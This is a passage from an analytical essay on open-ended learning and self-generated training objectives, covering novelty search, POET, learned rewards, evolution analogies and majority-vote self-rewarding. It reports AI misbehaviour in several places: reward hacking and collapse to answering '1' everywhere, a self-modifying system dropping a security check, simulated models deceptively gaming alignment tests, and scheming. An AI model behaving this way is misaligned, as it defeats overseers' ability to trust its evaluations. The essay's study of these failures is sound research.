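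The bottom row of the table shows the limits of this. With two outer walls removed, a robot could wander off into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search failed in 95 of 100 runs, with no statistically significant difference between it and the ordinary score. Its earlier success had therefore depended partly on the walls. Lehman and Stanley recommend the method for problems where the domain restricts what a system can do.

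### POET's obstacle courses

Novelty search still takes place in an environment that people built. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) had the algorithm generate environments as well. These were obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot. A short list of numbers described how hilly each course was, how wide its gaps were and how high its tree stumps were.

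POET starts with one easy course and one agent. Once the agent does well enough, the algorithm copies the course, changes it slightly and tries the existing agents on the new version. It discards the new course if it is too hard for every agent or if it is too easy. Otherwise, it copies the best-performing agent to the new course for further training, while training on the old course continues. Agents can also move between existing courses. Clune reports that many agents got stuck on a poor way of walking until an agent trained on another course moved to theirs and, after some practice, did much better. Hughes and colleagues say that POET's agents eventually managed courses that direct training could not solve.

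This is good evidence that a system can generate a useful curriculum. But POET changed only the courses. People wrote the reward, which was for crossing the course quickly, set the limits for "too hard" and "too easy", and chose which numbers described a course. As Clune admits, no setting of those numbers produces a door, a swimming pool or a game of chess. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to run out of novelty once its agents can cross every terrain those numbers can describe. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up paper, conceded that the original also had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

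### Why superhuman AI might have to be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues extend the argument beyond particular algorithms, claiming that open-endedness is an essential property of any artificial superhuman intelligence. They define such an intelligence as a system that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Their case depends on their definition of open-endedness, in which a system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or trained agents, and an observer tries to predict them.

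Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E for the average over any randomness in the system. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the observer stops learning at any point, there is always a later artifact that will be harder to predict than the one before it in the comparison. The system is learnable if

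for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

That is, seeing more of the sequence always helps the observer predict what comes later. A system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold.

An error of T − t is the simplest case that meets both conditions. An owner who has watched ten of a robot's chores would then have an error of 5 for the fifteenth and 10 for the twentieth, so later chores are harder to predict. After watching fourteen, the owner's error for the fifteenth would be only 1. The definition has no separate term for whether a chore is worth doing. The observer decides that by choosing ℓ, which determines which features count as errors when predicted wrongly. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix ℓ in advance, without knowledge of the system.

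Real systems meet the conditions only for a while. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants, kept surprising observers with new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call such systems finitely open-ended.

Hughes and colleagues argue from this definition that a superhuman system would have to keep making discoveries that people hadn't made. In their view, a model trained once on a fixed dataset can't do this indefinitely, because an observer who has learned the patterns in the data will have nothing new to learn from the model. A larger dataset probably wouldn't help, since people record their ideas but seldom how they arrived at them. A system would do better to learn as scientists do, by making hypotheses, testing them and building on the results. Hughes and colleagues accept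 that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, but claim that nobody could collect it efficiently in advance.

They also expected that scaling up models on passively collected data would soon stop producing large gains. Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, so the progress of the past two years doesn't show whether that forecast was right.

The claim that open-endedness is "essential" for superhuman AI has a difficulty when the observers are human. Hughes and colleagues say that a system whose artifacts became too complex for people to follow would no longer be open-ended for human observers, because it would fail the learnability condition. Such a system could still be superhuman. Open-endedness for human observers is therefore something people should want from a superhuman system, but not a requirement for being superhuman. Hughes and colleagues treat it that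 way when discussing safety, where one of the minimum requirements they propose is keeping people able to understand the system.

### From useful to necessary

Even if Hughes and colleagues are right that superhuman AI has to keep producing new and learnable things, it doesn't follow that the AI has to write its own training objective. One of their main examples of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. It kept finding strategies that surprised experts, who could then study them and improve. AlphaGo generated its own opponents through self-play, but it was rewarded for winning at Go, under rules that people wrote. Their definition of an open-ended system describes the system's output and doesn't specify where its objective comes from.

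People also had more of a role in the maze experiment than the title *Abandoning Objectives* suggests. Lehman and Stanley abandoned a fixed target, but they wrote the novelty formula, which stayed the same throughout. They also defined a robot's "behaviour" as its finishing point, and they still had to check every robot against the goal to know when to stop.

Lehman and Stanley tested how carefully people need to choose the behaviour measure. When they recorded the robot's position 200 times during each attempt, which produced 400 numbers instead of two, novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly. They also divided the maze into a grid and treated all finishing points in a square as identical. With only sixteen squares, the search still worked, but it took 117,107 attempts on average, about three times as many as before. However, when they described each robot only by its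 distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Two robots on opposite sides of a wall then looked the same if they were equally far from the goal, which hid the route. It seems the measure can be crude as long as it distinguishes behaviours that lead to different places. This is easy to judge in a maze, but nobody has an equally natural measure for a language model that could do almost anything with a computer.

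Clune doesn't think that novelty is enough either. He wants it combined with pressure to perform well, as in POET, and says that how to reward the environment generator is a wide open question. His most promising suggestion is to count an environment as useful if agents trained on earlier environments learn it faster than agents starting from scratch, and if agents make progress on it. The first condition would exclude arbitrary puzzles, and the second would exclude trivial and impossible environments. Both conditions are fixed rules that a person would write, so an AI-generating algorithm would still need people to choose some objectives, though fewer.

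He also allows for what he calls the target-task approach, in which a system generates its own training material to do well at a task people have specified. Clune and colleagues built one such system, a "generative teaching network". It produced artificial training images for a student network, which the researchers then tested on real handwritten digits. They adjusted the teaching network according to the student's errors. The student learned four times faster than it did from real images, even though a person would not recognise the artificial ones as digits. Clune writes that an AI-generating algorithm could in principle aim to pass the Turing test and stop when it succeeded.

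His reservation is that a target works only if the learner is already fairly close to it. That was a strong objection in 2019, since he had in mind systems that started from almost nothing. Language models, however, have already learned from an enormous record of human thought. If a model gets even a few hard problems right, training has something to reinforce, which was not true of the bacteria. This considerably weakens the argument from lack of signal. It weakens the argument from deception less, because a model that starts near the goal can still end up in a dead end.

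An advocate could answer that human culture, itself an open-ended process, produced the record that models learn from, and that models will need an open-ended process of their own once they have absorbed what people know. This seems to be the strongest argument that open-ended progress needs self-generated objectives, and the best test of it so far comes from mathematics.

### Solving problems that people posed

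On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published an unreleased model's results on 372 open mathematical problems, out of about 4,000 it had posed to the model (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026). The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 234, and settled special cases of another 27%. That is about one full solution for every seventeen problems posed. At least three of the results were of the kind that wins a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

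So a model can go well beyond existing human knowledge while people choose every problem, and without running through generations of environments as it works. This is some evidence against the view that objectives set by people can only take a model as far as what people already know.

The results are weaker evidence about training. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about how it trained the model or what data it added. He suggested that the results might come from clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, in a field where answers can be checked. If OpenAI did train the model on problems that a model had generated, part of its objective was self-generated, much as in Absolute Zero. Even then, a fixed proof checker could have determined what counted as correct. The results therefore count against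 the claim that a system must choose its own problems to make discoveries, but they leave open whether it must train on problems it generated.

The usual reply is that solving a posed problem is only part of research. Mathematicians chose these problems over many decades because they expected the solutions to matter, so the model didn't have to judge which problems were worth solving. Hughes and colleagues discuss the difficulty of generating good tasks, which they call the "problem problem", and warn that a system left to explore all of mathematics might get lost in obscure theorems. Picking from a list is easier than asking a new question that opens up a field. Ninety of the problems OpenAI's model solved are among 500 that AI systems had ranked as the most important open problems in mathematics, but those systems were ranking existing questions.

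The reply is fair as a point about research, but it conflates choosing what to work on with choosing what training will reward. A system can propose its own conjectures without setting its own rewards. People could train a model to ask good questions by having mathematicians grade its conjectures, or by rewarding conjectures that later turned out to be useful in proofs, and they would still be setting the objective.

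This arrangement might fail if the grades are poor. The value of a question can take decades to become clear, and experts who grade it sooner may prefer questions that resemble the ones they already know. They would then reject the kind of odd intermediate ideas that led to Stanley's skull. If every human standard for good questions is deceptive in this way, fixed objectives would hold research back. No experiment has shown that all human standards are deceptive, or that a standard generated by a model would be better. A model that learned its taste from human writing might well share the experts' preference for familiar questions.

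So far, there is good evidence that systems can gain from generating tasks, and from dropping a score that measures only the distance to a final goal. People can still choose what counts as success in both cases. The stronger claim, that progress will stop unless people give up that choice, is a conjecture about research more ambitious than anything yet tried.

### Clune's reasons for going ahead

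Clune has since co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to work on self-improving AI. Clune explains the decision in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. A person could accept the essay's reasoning and still think that superhuman AI might well be developed without self-generated objectives.

He argues that superintelligence could cure diseases, provide good education at almost no cost and supply what people need without destroying ecosystems, and he thinks these gains are likely to outweigh the harms. He writes about parents losing children to leukaemia, which is a serious point against delay because people will die in the meantime of diseases that a superintelligence might have cured.

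But these are benefits of superintelligence by any route, and his paper of 2019 said that this route was the more dangerous one. Besides the loss of control, he warned of a sudden jump in ability that nobody expected. The relevant comparison is with a slower and safer route to the same benefits. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if developers rely on self-generated objectives and q the chance if they take the slower route. Let V be the value of a good outcome, L the harm of a catastrophe and D the cost of the delay. Relying on self-generated objectives is then better only if

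(p − q) × (V + L) < D

If the loss from delay is a fiftieth of V + L, for example, the extra risk has to be less than two percentage points. V appears on the left because a catastrophe also destroys the benefits, so the greater the benefits expected from superintelligence, the greater the expected loss from the extra risk. The loss from delay may be greater too. Clune's essay doesn't estimate the time saved or the risk added, and without those estimates the size of the benefits can't show whether the extra risk is worth taking.

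His next reason is that humanity will make self-improving AI whatever he does, so people who care about safety should help build it. This argument is somewhat persuasive for an individual, because if several teams are going to attempt something dangerous, it is better that the careful ones know how it works.

Even if "someone will build it," it is still uncertain when, and how much safety research will exist by then. A new company brings money and talented people into the field and gives its competitors a reason to hurry. Each competitor can make the same argument, and together they may bring about what each considers inevitable. Clune's 2019 paper also makes this outcome look less inevitable. He wrote that very few scientists were pursuing AI-generating algorithms and urged the field to move a substantial share of its investment to them. He thought society would pursue this path if it proved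 to be the fastest, a narrower prediction than the essay's. His company will reduce the risk only if its safety work lowers it by more than the company's contribution to the pace raises it. The essay includes a promise to prioritize safety and expand that work as the technology grows more powerful, but it doesn't specify any result that would make the company stop.

The last reason is that open-ended search can itself make AI safer. Clune cites three projects that he or his colleagues worked on: Rainbow Teaming, Automated Capability Discovery and Foundation Model Self-Play. These methods automatically search advanced models for surprising abilities and failures, so that developers can correct the weaknesses. A search that rewards variety suits this work because a tester who looks only for known kinds of failure will miss the others.

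A search of this kind can find faults in a model, but it can't show that the model has none. Hughes and colleagues give an example from Go. Programs modelled on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, became far stronger than any human by playing against themselves, but researchers then found strategies that beat them and were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Self-play had not exposed this weakness. The possible failures of a general-purpose model also resemble the maze without its outer walls, where there was always something new to find but little of it was useful.

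Testing a model in this way also doesn't require training it on its own objectives. A developer could run Rainbow Teaming on a model whose objectives all came from people. Clune's last reason supports open-ended search as a tool for inspection, and a laboratory that never intended to build self-improving AI could use it just as well.

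## What control do designers lose when the objective is learned?

DERL's gains on unfamiliar household tasks are reason enough for developers to try self-generated objectives, even if they don't believe progress depends on them. Developers who do so give up some control over what the agent learns to do. How much depends on which choices people still make and which the outer loop makes.

### The two-level problem

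Let φ stand for the adjustable parts of an objective, such as the weights in a reward formula. Training on the reward r_φ produces an agent, written θ(φ) because it depends on φ. The outer loop looks for the best φ:

φ* = arg max J(θ(φ)), where θ(φ) = Train(r_φ)

People write the reward r in ordinary reinforcement learning, but when the reward is learned, they write J and set the search space, which is the range of rewards that φ can describe. J now stands for the meta-objective, which scores the trained agent, never the reward itself. "Arg max" means the value of φ that makes J largest. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the designer the leader and the learning agent the follower.

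*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) presents a system of this kind for designers who have a goal and some hints about how to reach it. A primary reward expresses the goal, such as one point for arriving at a destination, and an auxiliary reward expresses the hints, such as a bonus for getting closer. The system learns how to weight the two and can add its own correction. J counts only the primary reward, so the outer loop can cut the hints' weight to zero if they mislead the agent.

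In one test, an agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a maximum score of 500. The auxiliary reward encouraged it to imitate a policy that was bad at balancing. An agent trained on the plain sum of the task and auxiliary rewards scored 9.04, while one trained on the learned combination scored 475.5. When the auxiliary reward was helpful, the plain sum did slightly better, scoring 498.9 against 487.2. So if J is right, the outer loop can correct a designer's mistake, as DERL's did with the reversed formatting signal.

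However, what counts as a mistake depends on J. Gupta and colleagues call an auxiliary reward misspecified if the best policy for both rewards together may not be best for the primary reward alone. By that definition, a robot's penalty for breaking dishes is misspecified if its primary reward counts only finished chores and being careful slows it down.

### A robot that breaks things

Suppose a robot's training can end in one of two policies. In an evening, policy A finishes ten tasks and breaks three things, while policy B finishes eight tasks and breaks nothing. The owner thinks a breakage is as bad as two unfinished tasks, so A is worth 10 − 2 × 3 = 4 and B is worth 8.

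A designer who writes the reward by hand as tasks − 2 × breakages gets B. In the learned version of this example, the outer loop chooses the penalty w in tasks − w × breakages, and J counts only tasks.

| Penalty w | Reward for A | Reward for B | Policy that training produces | J | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | B | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8 | A | 10 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 8 | A | 10 | 4 |

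The outer loop will move away from the correct penalty because J is higher without it. Any w below two-thirds produces A, so the final reward could still include a breakage penalty too small to change what the robot does.

At exactly two-thirds, A and B both earn 8, so the reward no longer determines which policy training will produce. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that earlier work on this kind of reward design assumed a single best policy, although there may be several. When there are several, J depends on which one training finds.

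An outer loop keeps a term in the reward only to the extent that the term helps raise J. If designers value something for its own sake, they have to put it into J or place it where the outer loop can't change it. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with a simulated running robot, for example, the primary reward was for moving forward, and a small auxiliary penalty discouraged the robot from using too much force in its joints. When they made the penalty four times larger, ordinary training made no progress, but their method still taught the robot to run. This is a success in simulation, but an engineer who wanted to protect a real robot's joints would have needed to put the penalty in J, because nothing else would have kept it in the learned reward.

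*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* describes an experiment in which something similar happened to a system that rewrites its own instructions. Tasks that researchers had planted in a benchmark led the system to drop a security check, and its successors kept writing insecure code. Because the researchers meant to provoke this failure, the experiment doesn't show how often it would happen by accident.

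The breakage example is limited in two ways. First, it requires a conflict between speed and care. If some policy C finished ten tasks and broke nothing, a penalty of 2 would produce C, and changing the penalty would not improve J. Second, the example compares a reward that penalises breakage with a J that does not. A designer who penalises breakage in the reward would probably also do so in J, and if J subtracts more than two-thirds of a point per breakage, the outer loop will select B.

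Penalizing breakages in J helps only if the evaluation includes things to break. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, notes that researchers usually test evolved robots in simulations too sparse for harmful side effects to occur. Suppose J has the right penalty, but only a quarter of the houses used for evaluation contain anything fragile. Policy A then averages 10 − 2 × 0.75 = 8.5 and still beats B. A would win whenever fewer than a third of the houses contained fragile things. A hand-written reward would have the same weakness if the robot trained in these houses.

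Designers lose the ability to correct the robot directly. With a hand-written reward, an owner who finds a broken vase can ask for a larger penalty. An outer loop that controls the penalty may lower it again in the next round. The designer then has to work out what was missing from J, revise J, and wait for the outer loop to find a new reward, which may go wrong in some other way.

Designers still control the search space. They could hold the penalty at 2 and let the outer loop adjust everything else, or set a limit on breakages, though that raises other difficulties. They could also allow only changes that leave the best policy the same. Potential-based shaping does this by giving every situation a score and rewarding the agent by the change in score at each step. A robot that walks away from the sink and back again loses on the way out roughly what it gains on the way back, so it can't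 build up reward by going in circles.

Gupta and colleagues proved that, for a common family of learning methods, shaping rewards with this protection leave the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. A search space narrow enough to guarantee the right policy may therefore leave the outer loop with little useful to learn. The guarantee fails if the score depends on the agent's actions as well as its situation. In the pole-balancing test, action-based shaping scored 8.98 when its hints were good and 500 when they were bad.

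### Regulating an economy

In the breakage example, the designer can list both policies in advance. Nobody can do that in open-ended search, where many steps separate the designer's choices from the results. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman therefore compare the designer to an economy's regulator, who can tax pollution but can't say which engine a manufacturer will build as a result. They also compare the designer to an organisation that funds research, and to the creator of an online game whose players do things that nobody planned.

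Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and who may read the results. The open society will probably discover more, but some of its discoveries may be weapons. Tighter control over an open-ended search could likewise make the search less dangerous but lead to fewer useful discoveries, and Ecoffet and colleagues say nobody knows how best to balance the two.

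Experience with living things gives mixed evidence on how well indirect control works. Breeders turned wild foxes into tame ones in 30 generations by choosing which animals reproduced. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and people who brought cane toads to Australia to deal with a pest did great ecological damage without affecting the pest. The fox breeders could check each animal for tameness and select again in the next generation, whereas nobody could remove the toads once they were released. This suggests designers will have more control if they can check the agents at every round and keep mistakes inside the experiment.

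Ecoffet and colleagues propose measuring how much control is possible by training a controller that receives an exact statement of the ideal objective and chooses the explicit incentives for an open-ended search. This is the two-level problem with a perfect J. The experiment would show how precisely designers could steer the search if they had already written down what they want, but, as they point out, it wouldn't help anyone write it down. They also suggest copying a search partway through and continuing the copies with different random numbers to see how far their results diverge.

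The comparison with a regulator exaggerates the loss of control for a system as restricted as DERL. Its designers can test each trained model before releasing it and rerun the training if they dislike the result, which no regulator can do with an economy. The comparison suits Clune's full proposal much better, because the environments, learning rules and architectures would all change together.

### The example of evolution

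Human evolution is the main precedent for this indirect kind of design. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine that someone set it up to produce beneficial general intelligence, although its incentive refers to neither intelligence nor benefit. On their account, reason at first served survival and reproduction, but people then used it to question their desires and to build cultures and institutions with other aims.

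Much alignment research is about the danger of a powerful agent that sticks to a slightly wrong objective. The stock example is a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as it could. But designers who chose an objective only to stimulate invention may not want agents to stick to it. They might hope instead that agents depart from it, in the way that Ecoffet and colleagues think was so good for humans.

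Humans judge their departure from evolution's incentives by the values they ended up with, which complicates this hope. With AI, people are in evolution's position, as the source of the original incentive. Agents that outgrew that incentive might approve of their new values just as warmly, even if those values had no place for people. Ecoffet and colleagues note, however, that capable agents may be more likely to reason their way to the same morality as humans if moral realism is correct, meaning that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. Philosophers have not settled that question, so a designer can hardly rely on it.

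### Is evolution a fair model of AI training?

Many writers on AI risk conclude more broadly from evolution that an AI system may end up pursuing a goal other than the one people train it towards. Critics have disputed this argument for years, mostly by arguing that ordinary AI training is unlike evolution. Some of their objections don't apply when an outer loop chooses the objective.

Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) makes the most detailed case against using human evolution as evidence about AI training. Evolution changes genomes, and each genome builds a brain that then learns for a lifetime. Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, after which the learner dies and evolution takes one small step. Humans in ancestral and modern environments are therefore separate training runs of the same basic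 design, rather than one trained system behaving differently in a new environment. Pope thinks this two-level process predictably produces the gap between human values and reproductive success, and that AI developers don't train their systems this way.

Pope's argument is less reassuring for developers who use self-generated objectives than for other developers, because they do train in two levels. He says that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times the optimisation power of the outer loop, and let it run unsupervised. An outer loop that removes the penalty for breakages produces an objective that leaves out something people value. But the imbalance in optimisation power is far smaller than evolution's. Pope cites a two-level method that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its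 inner loop, and he expects larger ratios to be inefficient. Developers can also stop a run and inspect the agent, so the comparison with evolution probably overstates the danger even for self-generated objectives.

*We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, calls part of his essay misleading about evolutionary history and disputes his account of whether and how animals pass on what they learn in a lifetime. The dispute matters a lot for Pope's main subject, whether AI abilities will jump as suddenly as human abilities did, but less for his point about values, which depends on evolution having two levels.

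A more recent critic, writing as peralice, argues in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) that a genome could never specify an animal that wants something as abstract as genetic fitness in every environment, so evolution's failure to produce one is very weak evidence about training, which adjusts the artificial brain itself. The critic grants that selection for a criterion can produce agents with other goals, and that people would probably fail to get the AI they want by specifying only its architecture and a few training settings, but adds that "nobody is trying to do this." Clune's proposal comes close, since people would specify even less and leave the architecture to the search as well.

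Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, notes that evolution selects values only indirectly, by selecting genomes that build brains that learn values. Carlsmith suggests that evolution would be a better model of machine learning if one imagined it selecting whole brains. For learned objectives, though, evolution as it actually happened is the closer comparison, because an outer loop selects rewards or learning rules, which produce agents that may acquire values of their own.

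In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2021) expected people to design the learning algorithm for artificial general intelligence (AGI) themselves and leave only a few settings to automated search. He preferred to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write, and a human lifetime to the training run. At the time, he could say that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm. DiscoRL has since weakened that argument, although people still chose the general form of its rule. If a search writes part of the code, that search corresponds to evolution in Byrnes's comparison.

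Evolution is therefore a better model of self-generated objectives than of ordinary training, but it is a single case and differs from AI development in speed, scale and supervision. It supports the claim that agents can come to pursue something other than what the outer process selects for, though it can't show how likely this is.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) simulated a population in which models that did well on alignment tests passed on their traits. In most cases the population collapsed into deceptive models that scored highly but had low true value. Safe outcomes were possible when the evaluators improved and the tests also adapted. How often such a simulation ends badly depends on how it assumes test scores relate to true value, and nobody has measured that relation for real systems.

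### Hand-written rewards fail too

An advocate of learned objectives can reply that this argument compares them with an ideal that people rarely achieve, since hand-written rewards often fail. When the computer artist Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving forward, evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that fell forward. Lehman says researchers usually deal with such failures by patching the reward, finding a new exploit and patching it again. They seldom report these attempts, so published work makes hand-written rewards look more reliable than they are. If an outer loop can do the patching faster, learned rewards might contain fewer errors.

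Learning the reward might help under some conditions. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the basic problem is the same wherever a reward comes from: any practical reward is a simplified proxy for what people want, and it gives the same score to behaviours that people would regard very differently. If J counts tasks, it can't distinguish policy A from a policy that finishes ten tasks and breaks nothing. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to three forces, which they call compression, amplification and co-adaptation, and each suggests a condition under which learning the reward would help.

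Compression is the loss of detail when a single score stands for everything people care about. Learning the reward reduces error if J preserves more of that detail than a hand-written reward would. This is quite possible, because J can use checks that take too much work for everyday training. Lehman gives the example of measuring how dirty a carpet is before and after a robot cleans it. Nobody could do that by hand for a million practice attempts, but an owner might do it for the eight finished robots in a batch, and look for broken crockery at the same time. The outer loop could then learn a reward that is easy to compute and produces robots that pass this inspection. Learning the reward loses this advantage if J is only a crude count of tasks.

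Amplification is the pressure that training puts on a proxy's weak points. An outer loop increases this pressure by adding a second search to the agent's own. Suppose one candidate reward in a hundred produces an agent that fools J and gets the top score. A designer who tries one reward has a 1% chance of choosing such a reward. An outer loop that tries eight has about an 8% chance, and one that tries two hundred has about an 87% chance. More search therefore helps to find good rewards only while J is accurate. Designers could look for the point where the search starts to exploit J's errors instead by comparing J's scores with a separate, stricter inspection as the search continues.

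Co-adaptation occurs when the agent and its evaluator change in response to each other and end up with the same blind spots. People can avoid this by fixing the objective J in advance and keeping the agent from influencing it. It is harder to avoid if the system can also revise J, because a higher score may then mean only that the system has changed what it measures, as *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* warns. For example, a robot could improve its record by no longer counting chipped plates as broken, without handling plates any more carefully.

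## What happens when a model supplies its own reward?

In Absolute Zero, the model wrote its own problems, but a Python interpreter checked its answers. Other systems have no outside checker, and the model being trained supplies its own reward. Developers have good reason to want this, because most useful questions are hard to check automatically and people can't mark millions of long answers. But the reward in the two-level formula then depends on the agent's own parameters, so each update to the agent also changes its reward.

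### Agreement, confidence and self-grading

The simplest reward a model can supply for itself is a majority vote. The model attempts the same problem many times, say 32, and a program counts the final answers. Every attempt that ends in the most common answer gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. This can work in mathematics because correct solutions all end in the same answer, while incorrect solutions tend to end in many different ones.

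A confidence reward needs only one attempt. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, define one measure of confidence, called sequence surprisal:

U = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

Here pₜ is the probability the model gave the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a surprisal of about 0.34, while three tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.11. Training can reward low surprisal, but a low value shows only that this model was likely to produce the answer, not that the answer is correct.

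In Self-Rewarding Language Models, one model writes several responses to a request, scores them itself, and then trains on pairs of its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. Meta-Rewarding, a later version, adds a step that compares the model's judgments so that its judging can improve too. Yang and colleagues point out that many such methods still start from supervised training, or use prompts and grading formats that people wrote.

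Most of the evidence comes from majority voting on math problems, where researchers can withhold the answer key from training and still use it to check the model's answers.

### How voting can entrench a mistake

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a problem 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and other answers 25% of the time. Given enough attempts, the wrong answer wins the vote and earns a reward of 1 each time it appears. The average reward over all attempts is 0.4.

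In a simple model of learning, each answer has its own adjustable score, and raising the score makes the answer more probable. An update changes each score by the answer's probability times the gap between its reward and the average. The wrong answer's score rises by 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24. The right answer's score falls by 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14, and the score for the others falls by 0.10. Repeating the update gives these probabilities:

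| Updates | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 3 | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| 10 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The calculation treats the other answers as one answer and uses a step size of 1. Smaller steps would produce the same result more slowly. The right answer started only five points behind, but it gets no reward for coming second in the vote.

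Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state the general result as a proposition, which they call "Model Collapse". Let y* be the answer that the model is most likely to give to a problem x, and let C(y) be the number of times that y appears among the sampled answers. The reward is

r(x, y) = 1 if y has the highest count C, and 0 otherwise.

Training on this reward then drives the probability of y* towards 1, and if y* is wrong, the result is reward hacking.

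The proof assumes that each possible answer has its own independent score, as in the example. It also assumes that the learning rate is small, and that any penalty for moving away from the original model is too weak to matter. Zhang and colleagues show that the probability of y* rises at every step and can't exceed 1. That alone doesn't rule out its settling at, say, 0.8, but the assumption of independent scores does. If p is the probability of y*, its rate of increase is

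p² × [(1 − p)² + the sum of the squares of the other answers' probabilities],

which stays above zero until p reaches 1.

Two of the simplifications matter in practice. First, the proof assumes that the winner of each vote is the model's most likely answer. With 32 attempts at the odds above, the right answer would get more votes than the wrong one roughly a third of the time. A lucky run of early votes could therefore move training towards the right answer, although this becomes less likely as the wrong answer becomes more probable. Second, the proof uses independent scores, so training on one problem never affects another, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them.

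The same arithmetic explains why voting can help. If the right answer had been the one that started at 40%, its probability would have risen to 91%. Suppose a model is right in half of its attempts, but the right answer is its most common one on 70% of problems. Training it to always give its most common answer would raise its accuracy from 50% to 70%. If training on one problem never affected its answers to others, its accuracy could not rise above 70%.

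### Early gains, then the same answer to everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested majority voting over long training runs. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. For each update, it attempted 16 problems 32 times each. They trained separate copies on 12,000 problems from the MATH benchmark, 919 from past papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder set taken mostly from a competition-training website. For comparison, they trained other copies with the real answers.

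At its best, majority voting roughly doubled the model's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems it had not trained on. With MATH and AIME as training data, majority voting did about as well as training with the real answers. With DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance of training with the real answers.

The DAPO copy's accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the copy trained on real answers kept improving. As accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped, which meant that the model's attempts were suddenly agreeing with one another. The KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, also jumped. After 1,200 updates, the model was answering every problem with a few meaningless fragments followed by the number 1.

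Ending every attempt at every problem in 1 earns the highest possible reward, because every attempt then agrees with the majority. A similar collapse occurred on MATH after more than two passes through the problems, and on DAPO with a newer model twice the size.

But collapse did not always follow. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on just the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, its attempts at nearly every problem came to agree on one answer, and its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that once the attempts at each problem agree, they all receive the same reward and learning stops. With a large set, the model keeps getting new problems on which its attempts disagree, and the easiest way to make them agree may be to give an answer that doesn't depend on the problem.

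### Fixes for the collapse

The most direct fix was to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, with their answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at almost the same point. This method needs few problems with known answers, but it brings back an outside verifier.

Another fix was to take the votes once, from the original model, and use the winning answers as fixed labels. A model that answers 1 to everything then gets almost no reward, because the labels no longer change with its answers. Training became much more stable, and the results were about as good as with fresh votes. But a label the original model got wrong stays wrong, however much the model in training improves.

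They also tried training only on the easiest third of DAPO. The model did not collapse in three passes through the data, whether they chose those problems using real answers or by how strongly the original model's attempts agreed. It did about as well as a model trained with real answers on the whole set. But the model's attempts agreed about 90% of the time from early on, which left it little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues accept that longer training could still cause a collapse.

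Zhang and colleagues changed the reward itself. They split each solution into steps and measured which candidate answer the model rated most likely after each step. A solution scores well if most of its steps favour its own final answer and if they settle on that answer early. In their tests on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, 82% of the steps in correct solutions favoured the final answer, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward, plus a bonus for exploring less likely steps, scored 68.2% on a standard set of MATH problems. Training with known correct answers gave between 66.8% and 67.6%, depending on the algorithm, and majority voting gave 67.8%.

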